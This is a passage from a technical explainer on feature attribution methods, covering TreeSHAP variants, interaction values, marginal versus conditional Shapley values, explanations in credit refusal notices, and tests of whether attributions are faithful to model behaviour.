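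It is also more accurate for very deep trees. In those trees, TreeSHAP subtracts totals so large that rounding errors build up, and beyond a depth of 32 its attributions stopped adding up to the prediction. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that for single features their calculation is equivalent to that of TreeGrad-Shap, another method from 2026. They mainly add an extension to interactions and a fast implementation. XGBoost switched to the new algorithm in June 2026 for both speed and numerical stability, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*.

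Mohammadi and colleagues apply the same integral to any model whose output is a product of one factor per feature, or a sum of such products. These models include trees and the Cox model, which medical researchers use to predict survival. Suppose one gene doubles a patient's relative risk and another triples it, so together they raise it from a reference of 1 to 6. The first gene adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The second gene adds 2 or 4, so its Shapley value is 3.

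The QuadraSHAP method lets the user set a maximum error and calculates in advance how many points will keep the error within that limit, apart from rounding. In a test on a Cox model with 396,065 features for brain tumour patients, an exact calculation needed 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With a maximum error of one millionth, 41 to 53 points were enough and the calculation took 0.36 seconds. These times exclude preparing the points, but a user can do that once and reuse them.

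### Separate and joint effects

Even an exact Shapley value is one number per feature, so it mixes a feature's effect alone with its effect in combination with others. For example, a second model might start from a score of −40 and add 60 points for each symptom. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, this model and Model A both average 20 and return 80 for a patient with both symptoms. For that patient, the Shapley values of fever and cough are 30 points each in both models. But for a patient with only a fever, the second model returns 20 and Model A returns 0.

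SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, tell these models apart. For two features i and j, they start from the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects:

∇ᵢⱼ(S) = F(S ∪ {i, j}) − F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S ∪ {j}) + F(S)

They average this over the sets S of other features, with weights similar to the Shapley value's, and give half to each of the two features. A feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its halves of these interactions. Model A has only two features, so S is always empty and the interaction is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. Each symptom's Shapley value of 30 is a main effect of 20 plus 10, its half of the interaction.

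| Model | Shapley values (fever, cough) | Main effects (fever, cough) | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, both symptoms needed | 30, 30 | 20, 20 | 20 |
| Model B, 10 extra points for cough | 30, 35 | 20, 25 | 20 |
| Separate effects of 60 points | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0 |
| Either symptom enough for 80 points | 10, 10 | 20, 20 | −20 |

The first and last rows have the same main effects, and the sign of the interaction shows whether the symptoms reinforce or replace each other. In Model B, the 10 extra points for cough appear only in cough's main effect. They raise it by 5 because half of all patients have a cough, so the average prediction also rises by 5.

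A main effect is still easy to misread. Fever's main effect of 20 in Model A means that learning that a patient has a fever, before we know whether they have a cough, raises the average output from 20 to 40. It doesn't mean that a fever without a cough adds 20 points, since the output for such a patient is 0.

Interaction values can show patterns that are not visible when each feature gets a single score. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people. A single attribution to blood pressure would combine this interaction with the general effect of blood pressure.

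TreeSHAP computes the interactions by running twice for each feature, once with that feature always visible and once with it always hidden, so the running time grows with the number of features. Quadrature-TreeSHAP speeds up interactions more than single scores. On an ordinary processor, it was 3.8 to 58 times as fast for pairs, with a median of 12.9. On a graphics processor, however, it was slower than the existing version for three of the 11 models with results.

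Pairwise values also can't isolate the effect of three conditions that are all necessary, so they absorb the effect of the whole group. Wettenstein and colleagues' method can compute interactions among three or more features. For one model with 54 features, it cut the time to compute all the three-way values for a single prediction from 3.7 seconds to 0.19. But 54 features form 24,804 groups of three, so the user still has to decide which values to look at.

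## Equal predictions from different trees

Two decision trees can test features in a different order and still return the same output for every input. An attribution method is implementation invariant if it always gives such trees the same attributions. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is not implementation invariant. It averages over every order in which features can be revealed, but the order of a tree's tests still affects how it averages over hidden features.

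Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, and returns 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Of 100 training cases, 40 are (1, 1), 40 are (0, 0), 10 are (1, 0) and 10 are (0, 1). Tree 1 tests x₁ first. The 50 cases with x₁ = 0 go to a leaf with value 0. The other 50 are then split on x₂, with 10 going to a leaf with value 0 and 40 to a leaf with value 1. Tree 2 does the same with the features swapped.

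For the input (1, 1), path-dependent TreeSHAP gets these averages from Tree 1:

- Neither feature visible: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.4
- Only x₁ visible: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- Only x₂ visible: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Both visible: 1

Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values:

φ₁ = ½ [(0.8 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.45

φ₂ = ½ [(0.5 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.15

Tree 2 gives x₁ 0.15 and x₂ 0.45. The marginal average, which draws a hidden value from all cases, and the conditional average, which draws it only from cases that match the visible features, do not depend on the tree:

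| Method | Average with only x₁ visible | Average with only x₂ visible | φ₁ | φ₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path-dependent, Tree 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, Tree 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The calculation is ½ [(0.5 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.3 for the marginal values and ½ [(0.8 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.3 for the conditional values.

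As the table shows, hiding x₂ in Tree 1 gives the conditional average, 0.8, because only cases with x₁ = 1 reach the test of x₂. Hiding x₁ gives the marginal average, 0.5, because all the cases reach the test of x₁. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore treats the two features differently although the model does not. If the features were independent, the two kinds of average would be equal and the problem would disappear.

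Path contributions have the same weakness. They give x₁ 0.4 and x₂ 0.2 in Tree 1 and the reverse in Tree 2. In this case, averaging over orders makes the split less equal.

A developer inspecting a particular tree may have good reason to care which test comes first, but a patient or loan applicant is affected only by the output. If the trees give the same output for every possible input, nothing either person could change would make the outputs differ, so it is hard to see why the trees' explanations should differ.

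### Two trees that fit equally well

One could object that training picks the best tree, so an equivalent tree that nobody built is irrelevant. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, answer this with two equivalent trees that fit the data almost equally well. Their model has two features and three possible outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Share of cases | Output |
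| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | Negative | 33% | 2.03 |
| Positive | Negative | 1% | 2.03 |
| Negative | Positive | 27% | 1 |
| Positive | Positive | 39% | 2 |

Splitting on x₂ first leaves an average squared error of 0.160, and splitting on x₁ first leaves 0.158. A slightly different training sample could easily reverse this order. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* that small changes in the training data can considerably change a tree and its attributions.

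The average output is 1.74, so for the 27% of cases in the third row, the attributions have to explain a drop of 0.74:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path-dependent, x₂ tested first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, x₁ tested first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The low output is attributed mostly to x₁ with one tree and mostly to x₂ with the other. The marginal values are close to each other, which seems reasonable because changing the sign of either feature would raise the output to about 2.

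As with path contributions, an ensemble can average out the difference. A forest with equal numbers of Tree 1 and Tree 2 would give each feature an attribution of 0.3, the marginal value.

### Errors that more data does not remove

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent TreeSHAP need not give accurate marginal Shapley values, however much data is used to estimate the covers in a tree.

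In their counterexample, each of two features is either low or high. Both are low in 20% of cases, both are high in 60%, and each mixed combination occurs in 10%. The model returns 10 if the features match and −5 if they don't. For an input with two low values, the marginal Shapley value of x₁ is 1.5. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives x₁ a value of 4.25 if the tree tests x₁ first and −1.25 if it tests x₂ first, so even the sign depends on the tree.

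The error comes from the average with only x₁ visible. Over all cases, x₂ is low 30% of the time, so the marginal average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5. Among cases with a low x₁, however, x₂ is low two-thirds of the time. If the tree tests x₁ first, path-dependent TreeSHAP uses this share and gets ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × (−5) = 5. More data makes the estimate of two-thirds more precise but doesn't move it toward 30%. The attribution of x₁ is therefore too high by half the difference between 5 and −0.5, or 2.75.

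Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with two features correlated at only 0.3. They drew outcomes from the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ plus noise, trained XGBoost models on 500 or 5,000 cases, and repeated this 100 times. With more data, the error of their own method, FastPD, fell substantially, but the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP did not. In further simulations with eight features, path-dependent TreeSHAP did noticeably worse at a correlation of 0.7. These models were ensembles, so combining many trees did not remove the error.

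Path-dependent TreeSHAP was less accurate than FastPD even when the features were uncorrelated. At a node deep in a tree, TreeSHAP averages over only the training cases that reached that node, whereas FastPD can use the whole sample.

On real data, Liu and colleagues compared the average size of the largest main effects and interactions in XGBoost models for 96 public datasets. The path-dependent results differed from FastPD's by more than 30% in 33 of the datasets. In a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, the FastPD results showed a slightly more positive effect of being of prime working age for husbands than for wives. The path-dependent results showed no such difference. These comparisons concern averages over many people, so they don't show how often the top feature changes for an individual.

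### Interventional TreeSHAP

Interventional TreeSHAP estimates marginal Shapley values with a background sample, which is a set of real cases that supply the values of hidden features. It compares the input with each background case in turn and averages the results. If the background consists of the 100 training cases from the first example, the input (1, 1) gets these attributions:

| Background case | Number of cases | φ₁ | φ₂ |
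| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When the input is compared with (1, 0), for example, only x₂ differs, so x₂ gets all the credit for raising the output from 0 to 1. The calculation depends only on the model's outputs, so Tree 1 and Tree 2 give the same result.

The drawback is the running time, which for one prediction is proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the size of the background sample. A smaller sample is faster but less accurate. In the example, the attribution of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.03 with 100 random background cases and about 0.01 with 1,000. Filom and colleagues report that the software's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 cases, and that the experiments in the original work on interventional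 TreeSHAP used 200.

FastPD avoids going through the background sample again for every prediction. It sends the sample through each tree once and stores, at every leaf, how many cases would arrive there if the tree ignored the tests on certain features. For the leaf with the value 1 in Tree 1, the counts are as follows:

| Tests ignored | Cases that would reach the leaf |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40 |
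| x₁ | 50 |
| x₂ | 50 |
| Both | 100 |

To find the average output with only x₁ visible, FastPD checks that the input passes the test on x₁ and looks up the count made without that test. The result is 1 × 50/100 = 0.5, the marginal average. FastPD can reuse the same counts for every later input.

Interventional TreeSHAP's running time grows with the number of inputs times the number of background cases, while FastPD's grows with their sum. Liu and colleagues tested both on a model with 20 trees of depth 5, using the same cases as inputs and as background. When they increased the number of cases from 1,000 to 8,000, interventional TreeSHAP took about 60 times as long, and FastPD took seven to eight times as long. With 8,000 cases, FastPD needed 1.26 seconds and interventional TreeSHAP at least 295. Path-dependent TreeSHAP was the fastest, at 0.09 seconds.

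FastPD works best with shallow trees because the number of sets of tests to ignore doubles with each feature a path tests, from 64 for six features to 65,536 for 16. XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6, so FastPD is practical for many models in use. It also provides the averages needed to separate main effects from interactions.

Filom and colleagues found an even faster solution for CatBoost, a library whose trees apply the same test at every node on a given level. Such a tree has a leaf for every combination of test results, so the leaves' covers contain all the information needed for the marginal averages. A program can calculate the Shapley values for every leaf in advance and then look them up. Tree 1 doesn't store enough for this, because its leaf for x₁ = 0 contains 50 cases with no record of x₂.

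Wettenstein and colleagues say that path-dependent TreeSHAP is still the most widely used version despite these alternatives, and they acknowledge that it can give different attributions for equivalent trees. Their quadrature method computes the same values faster, so it would also give 0.45 and 0.15 for Tree 1.

One study suggests that the choice often matters little for overall rankings. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (September 2026), Padi, Morampudi and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict whether students on a tutoring platform would answer a question correctly. They used 13 features and two datasets, from 2009 and 2012, and gave interventional TreeSHAP a background sample of 1,000 cases. The two methods' rankings of the features by average attribution size had a correlation of 0.996 on the 2009 data and 0.989 on the 2012 data.

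The sizes differed more than the ranks:

| Feature | Dataset | Path-dependent | Interventional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier accuracy on the same skill | 2009 | 0.360 | 0.304 |
| Response time | 2009 | 0.291 | 0.308 |
| Earlier accuracy on the same skill | 2012 | 0.322 | 0.280 |
| Position in the sequence of questions | 2012 | 0.044 | 0.058 |

In the 2009 data, earlier accuracy and response time swapped second and third place. In the 2012 data, interventional TreeSHAP gave about a third more credit to position in the sequence, which was strongly correlated with the number of sessions so far. Padi and colleagues compared only averages over thousands of answers. Differences in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so the explanation for an individual student could change much more.

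### True to the model or true to the data

Marginal and conditional Shapley values are both implementation invariant, but they agree in the first example only because the two features play identical roles. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. The two features are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), there is 0.5 to divide. The marginal method gives all of it to x₁. With conditional averages, as with the ignored pixel in the section on fills, x₂ gets

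φ₂ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

although the model never uses it.

Janzing and colleagues regard this as a mistake about causes. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the features in the real world. Measuring the effect of one input therefore means setting it to a value and letting the others vary as they usually do, which gives the marginal average. This breaks the correlation between visible and hidden features but keeps the correlations among the hidden ones. Lundberg and Lee proposed conditional averages in 2017 and used marginal ones as an approximation because they are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was already the right method, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional average make it worse.

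The main objection to the marginal average is that it tests the model on inputs that never occur. For example, it can combine one loan applicant's age of 22 with another's 30 years of employment. Sarpong and Commey write that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection for risk management, where such inputs can lead to implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

A linear example shows how large the differences in attribution can get. Suppose f = 10x₁ − 9x₂, the two features are always equal, and their average is 0. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The marginal attributions are 10 and −9, while the conditional ones are 0.5 each. The model f = x₁ gives the same output for every input that can occur, but its marginal attributions are 1 and 0. Its conditional attributions are still 0.5 each.

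The marginal method gives the same attributions to models that agree on all inputs, including impossible ones, while the conditional method requires agreement only on inputs that occur. The attributions of 10 and −9 describe the formula correctly, and they would be useful to someone worried about a data-entry error that changes only one of the two features. But they would be a strange answer for someone who wants to know what these features indicate about a typical customer.

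Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They found that one method worked better for credit risk and another for biological research. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the lender's model used. A biologist may care about every gene that carries information about a disease, even if the model used only one of two correlated genes.

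Liu and colleagues add that impossible inputs are less of a problem when the aim is to understand the model itself, since its behaviour on unusual inputs can be of interest. If the aim is to learn about the world, the data can't show what would happen for combinations that never occur without further assumptions.

Conditional averages are also harder to obtain in practice, because they require an estimate of how the hidden features depend on the visible ones for every set of visible features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this difficulty as their drawback compared with marginal averages. Errors in these estimates carry over into the attributions.

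Correlated features can also share a single attribution. In the linear example, hiding x₁ and x₂ together gives the pair a score of 1 with either method and for either model. In the first example, the pair gets 0.6 for both trees, even with path-dependent TreeSHAP. The user loses the separate scores, but the data may not support them anyway when two features nearly always change together. Sarpong and Commey mention another compromise, which keeps the marginal approach but tests only realistic combinations.

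Even with the marginal method, a different background sample can change the explanation of the same prediction. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, and each feature is either 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of background cases and x₂ is 2 in only 10%, the input (2, 2) gives x₁ an attribution of 0.1 and x₂ one of 0.9, although the two features have the same role in the formula. Janzing and colleagues defend this result on the grounds that the value of x₂ is further from its average, so it does more to explain why the output is unusual.

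### Reasons for refusing credit

These differences matter legally in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell applicants why they refused them credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the notice must either include the specific reasons or say that the applicant has a right to request them. The rule, as quoted in the forum thread *reg b adverse action*, requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal ones. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

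The latest changes to Regulation B, which took effect on July 21, 2026, do not remove the duty to give reasons. The CFPB, the federal agency that issued them, lists changes to the provisions on disparate impact (rules that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group), discouraging people from applying, and special purpose credit programs. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes the same three changes.

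Suppose a lender uses Filom and colleagues' model, which outputs 1, 2 or 2.03, as a credit score and refuses everyone who scores 1. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would give x₁ as the principal reason for every refusal if the tree tests x₂ first, and x₂ if it tests x₁ first. The lender could retrain the model, refuse the same people and send them all notices with a different principal reason. Filom and colleagues, who worked at Discover Financial Services, a US credit card company, mention such notices as a use for feature attributions.

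The swap would not matter if the notice listed both features, but if the lender reported only the top few of many features, a change in rank could remove a reason from the notice.

Another risk for a lender is that conditional attributions could name a feature the model doesn't use. CFPB guidance reposted by Compliance Alliance stresses accurately describing the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". Marginal attributions fit that wording better because they always give 0 to a feature the model ignores.

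The lender still has to choose a background sample. A person's income may be average among all applicants and contribute almost nothing to the refusal, but low among approved applicants and become the principal reason when only they are used as the background. Both attributions can be correct because they explain the refusal relative to different groups. The comparison with approved applicants is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to know how they fell short of approval.

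## Whether attributions predict model behaviour

An applicant who learns that low income was the main reason for a refusal will probably expect a higher income to help. The attribution supports this expectation only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does when its input changes. An input can change in countless ways, so a test of faithfulness can cover only some of them. The common tests hide features, which again raises the question of what values should replace them.

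### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test from the RISE experiments, also called pixel-flipping, removes regions from the highest score to the lowest and measures the area under the curve of outputs. A smaller area is better. Suppose four regions contribute 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to a "dog" score of 0.9. Removing them in this order gives outputs of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the area is

(0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0/2) / 4 ≈ 0.34

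The opposite order gives 0.56. The insertion test restores hidden regions in order from highest score to lowest, so a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single figure.

Both tests use only the order of the scores. They would give the same result for attributions of 20 and 40 as for 39 and 40, so they can't show whether a feature's share is the right size.

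They also favour attributions made with the same fill as the test. Suppose a network recognises a black cat in front of a white wall with a score of 0.90. With black as the fill, covering the ears lowers the score to 0.85, and covering the wall lowers it to 0.60 because the cat's outline disappears. With white, covering the ears lowers it to 0.50 and covering the wall to 0.85. Occlusion with black therefore ranks the wall first, and occlusion with white ranks the ears first. This is the output after a deletion test removes the top region of each map:

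| | Test uses black | Test uses white |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map made with black | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Map made with white | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Each map scores best on the test that replaces removed features with the same fill the map used. García-Peguinho and colleagues call such evaluation circular and chose not to use faithfulness tests. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that the ranking of attribution methods in these tests depends heavily on the fill.

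The same problem occurs with language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing features, should in theory get the best possible result on tests that measure changes in probability. This is guaranteed only for the first feature removed, since scores for single features can miss redundancy. The paper instead measures how often the predicted class changes, which may reduce Value Zeroing's advantage.

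*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* ranks regions by optimising the insertion and deletion curves directly. This is reasonable if the goal is to learn which regions matter under a particular fill. But a high score on those curves is then not independent evidence that the ranking is right, and the paper sensibly evaluates its results with two kinds of perturbation.

The output can also fall quickly because removing pixels makes the input unusual, rather than because information is lost. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that both contribute to the fall, and that isolated altered pixels are part of the cause. Samek and colleagues filled removed pixels from their surroundings to try to avoid visible artefacts. In their test, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from a reference image to the input, made the output fall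 fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. They connect this pattern to adversarial examples, which did not affect occlusion.

### Random explanations as a control

A simple way to check a test of attributions is to run it on explanations that can't be right, such as random rankings. Jain and colleagues did this with the top-k test, which blacks out the patches that an explanation ranks highest. On ResNet-50, random rankings changed the predictions about as fast as LIME's explanations did. A researcher who tested only LIME's explanations would have seen the predictions change quickly and might have concluded that LIME worked well.

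On the vision transformer, LIME's explanations of the network itself did best, and explanations of a copy trained from a different random initialization came second. We would expect this order if the test works, since two copies of a network probably rely on similar but not identical evidence.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate lost information from strange inputs by training new models on the altered images. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works like this:

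1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each method and percentage.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better ranking.

The new networks were trained on images containing the fill, so it should no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on normal ImageNet images. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks reached 63.53%. Most of the fall in the ordinary deletion test therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

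Three popular gradient methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than random rankings, and usually worse, on all three image collections in the study. They also failed to beat an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network. Two methods that combine several noisy gradient maps did much better than random rankings.

None of these is a perturbation method, so the result isn't direct evidence against occlusion or LIME. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10's small photographs and found that extremal perturbations, the mask search with a fixed area, was among the best methods. With Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Smoothness may explain part of the difference,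 since smoothing another method's map improved its result to the same level.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the attributions explain. *GANMEX* (2020) says that the result indicates more about whether a method finds the dataset's key features than about whether it explains the original model. Suppose two features are identical and a model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the first feature. If we remove that feature and retrain, the new model uses the copy and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct attribution a low score.

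Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the features may have been useless, or other features may carry the same information. They therefore remove features at several levels, hoping to see accuracy drop sharply once the last copy of that information is gone.

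They also show why the ordinary test needs a control. They used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the informative features began to be removed.

Models may also infer the class from the shape of a mask, according to work cited by García-Peguinho and colleagues. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a dog, it leaves a dog-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognise. ROAR could then penalise an accurate map relative to random removal, which leaves no such clue. This might explain some of the poor results, though probably not the failure of scattered gradient maps.

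ROAR is therefore better at showing which pixels carry information about the class than which ones a particular network uses.

### Disagreement between methods

Without a reliable test, many people compare several explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They cared mostly about the top features and their order and signs. Almost all thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared.

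The researchers turned these concerns into six measures, including feature agreement, rank agreement and rank correlation. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both lists. Rank correlation compares the whole order. For example, the lists A, B, C, D and D, A, B, C have a feature agreement of 1 but a rank agreement of 0.

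They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. These are some of the results:

| Data and model | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Defendants, neural network | 10 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some people |
| News articles, neural network | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs, among the top 11 words |
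| Photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP | Feature agreement 0.95, rank correlation 0.90 |
| Photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation 0.001 |

Some of these numbers are hard to judge without knowing what chance would give. Each defendant is described by only seven features, so two random top-five lists would share 71% of their features on average. For the news articles, which had about 44 words each, random lists would have a rank agreement of about 0.02, so a value just below 0.1 is low but still several times higher than chance.

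LIME and KernelSHAP agree closely on photographs, as expected, since both fit linear surrogates to images with super-pixels switched on and off. Both can still be wrong, because a misleading fill can affect them in the same way. Methods can also disagree without either being wrong. In the fever tree, cough has a path contribution of 40 and an occlusion score of 80, and both are correct because they measure different quantities.

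In practice, people rarely choose between attribution methods by how well they predict model behaviour. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When KernelSHAP was one of the two disagreeing methods, they chose it 66.7% of the time.

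### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves from four premises that a large group of attribution methods can't be guaranteed to show how a model's output responds to a small change in one feature.

Completeness is local accuracy with the model's average output over a baseline as the starting value. The baseline can be a background sample or a single reference input.

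If the model is a sum of separate effects, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), linearity requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its own effect were the whole model. The condition does not apply to models with interactions.

The feature must take a range of values, and some baseline values must lie outside the small interval the user asks about. A background sample nearly always meets this condition.

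The class of models must be rich enough that the user can't rule out models that behave in either of the two ways in question near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks can behave like this, but linear models can't because their slope is the same everywhere.

The proof constructs models that have the same attribution but respond differently. In a small example, four models score loan applicants by income alone, and the applicant earns $50,000. The background sample has 100 people, with 40, 5, 10, 5 and 40 at the five incomes in the table.

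| Income, in thousands | 30 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 70 | Attribution at 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 8 |
| Model B | 40 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 8 |
| Model C | 80 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 | −8 |
| Model D | 60 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 0 |

Model A's average output over the sample is 52, so completeness requires an attribution of 60 − 52 = 8. The same calculation gives 8 for Model B, but earning $5,000 more raises the score by 5 in Model A and lowers it by 5 in Model B. Models A, C and D respond identically to a small raise, yet their attributions are 8, −8 and 0. The attribution depends heavily on the model's scores for people who earn $30,000, which are irrelevant to the applicant's question. The example extends to models with more features because, by linearity, adding separate effects for age or debt doesn't change the attribution of income.

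Now suppose someone uses any rule to guess from the attribution whether a raise would help. When the attribution is 8, the rule answers "yes" with some probability p. It is then right with probability p for Model A and 1 − p for Model B. These add up to 1, just as they would for a coin toss. The theorem states this in terms of specificity and sensitivity, which are the guaranteed probabilities of a right answer for the two kinds of model:

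specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Marginal Shapley values have both completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows that these properties don't make them informative about the model's response. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as a proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once, which is a different claim.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't imply that attributions are wrong half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of these models. For example, x² − x has a slope of +1 at x = 1, but its attribution there is −0.75 if the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75.

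### Which methods the theorem covers

Only some of the methods described so far meet the conditions of completeness and linearity:

| Method | Complete | Linear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal Shapley values, including interventional TreeSHAP | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional Shapley values | Yes | Only if features are independent |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Yes | Only if features are independent |
| Path contributions | Yes | Only if features are independent |
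| Occlusion with a fixed fill | No | Yes |

KernelSHAP belongs in the first row if it uses every mask and takes the replacement values for masked features from a background sample or a fixed reference. Conditional Shapley values do not satisfy linearity because they can assign credit to a feature the model does not use if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional Shapley values but leave the proof to future work.

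Tree models don't strictly satisfy the richness condition either, because their outputs change in steps, but the same problem can still arise. A tree can reproduce every row of the income table by splitting between the listed incomes. Because the tree tests only one feature, path contributions and both versions of TreeSHAP equal the leaf value minus the root average. With the 100 people as training cases, all three equal 8 for both Model A and Model B.

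The theorem doesn't cover occlusion, because occlusion scores don't add up to the total change in the prediction when features interact. But the counterexamples in the proof are sums of separate effects, and occlusion scores do add up on such models, so the same argument applies. With $30,000 as the fill, occlusion gives both Model A and Model B a score of 20. An image version of LIME that keeps all its coefficients has the same limitation, because its coefficients equal the occlusion scores when the model is a sum of separate effects.

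An occlusion score still correctly measures the effect of one replacement. In both models, replacing an income of $50,000 with $30,000 lowers the output by 20, but this isn't evidence about an income of $55,000. When a feature has only two values, as in the fever tree, replacing one with the other is the only possible change.

### How the methods did on trained networks

Attributions might predict the behaviour of real networks better than that of the constructed examples, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and computed attributions for 20 cases with each network. They measured the true response by running the network on 20 copies of each case with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. They then checked whether the attribution showed which direction of change raised the output, and whether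 it showed that the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images. The version of LIME in this study adds small random noise to the feature values, so it estimates the model's local slope, unlike the version that hides super-pixels.

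These experiments are somewhat unfair to SHAP. They used the rule that increasing a feature raises the score if its attribution exceeds a threshold. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income, and the average income is $50,000. An applicant who earns $40,000 gets an attribution of 2 × (40 − 50) = −20 because their income is below average, although a higher income would raise their score. The rule would therefore do poorly even on a linear model, where dividing −20 by the difference of −10 gives the correct slope of 2. The theorem rules out a guarantee for any rule, but the experiments tested only this one, which many users probably apply as well.

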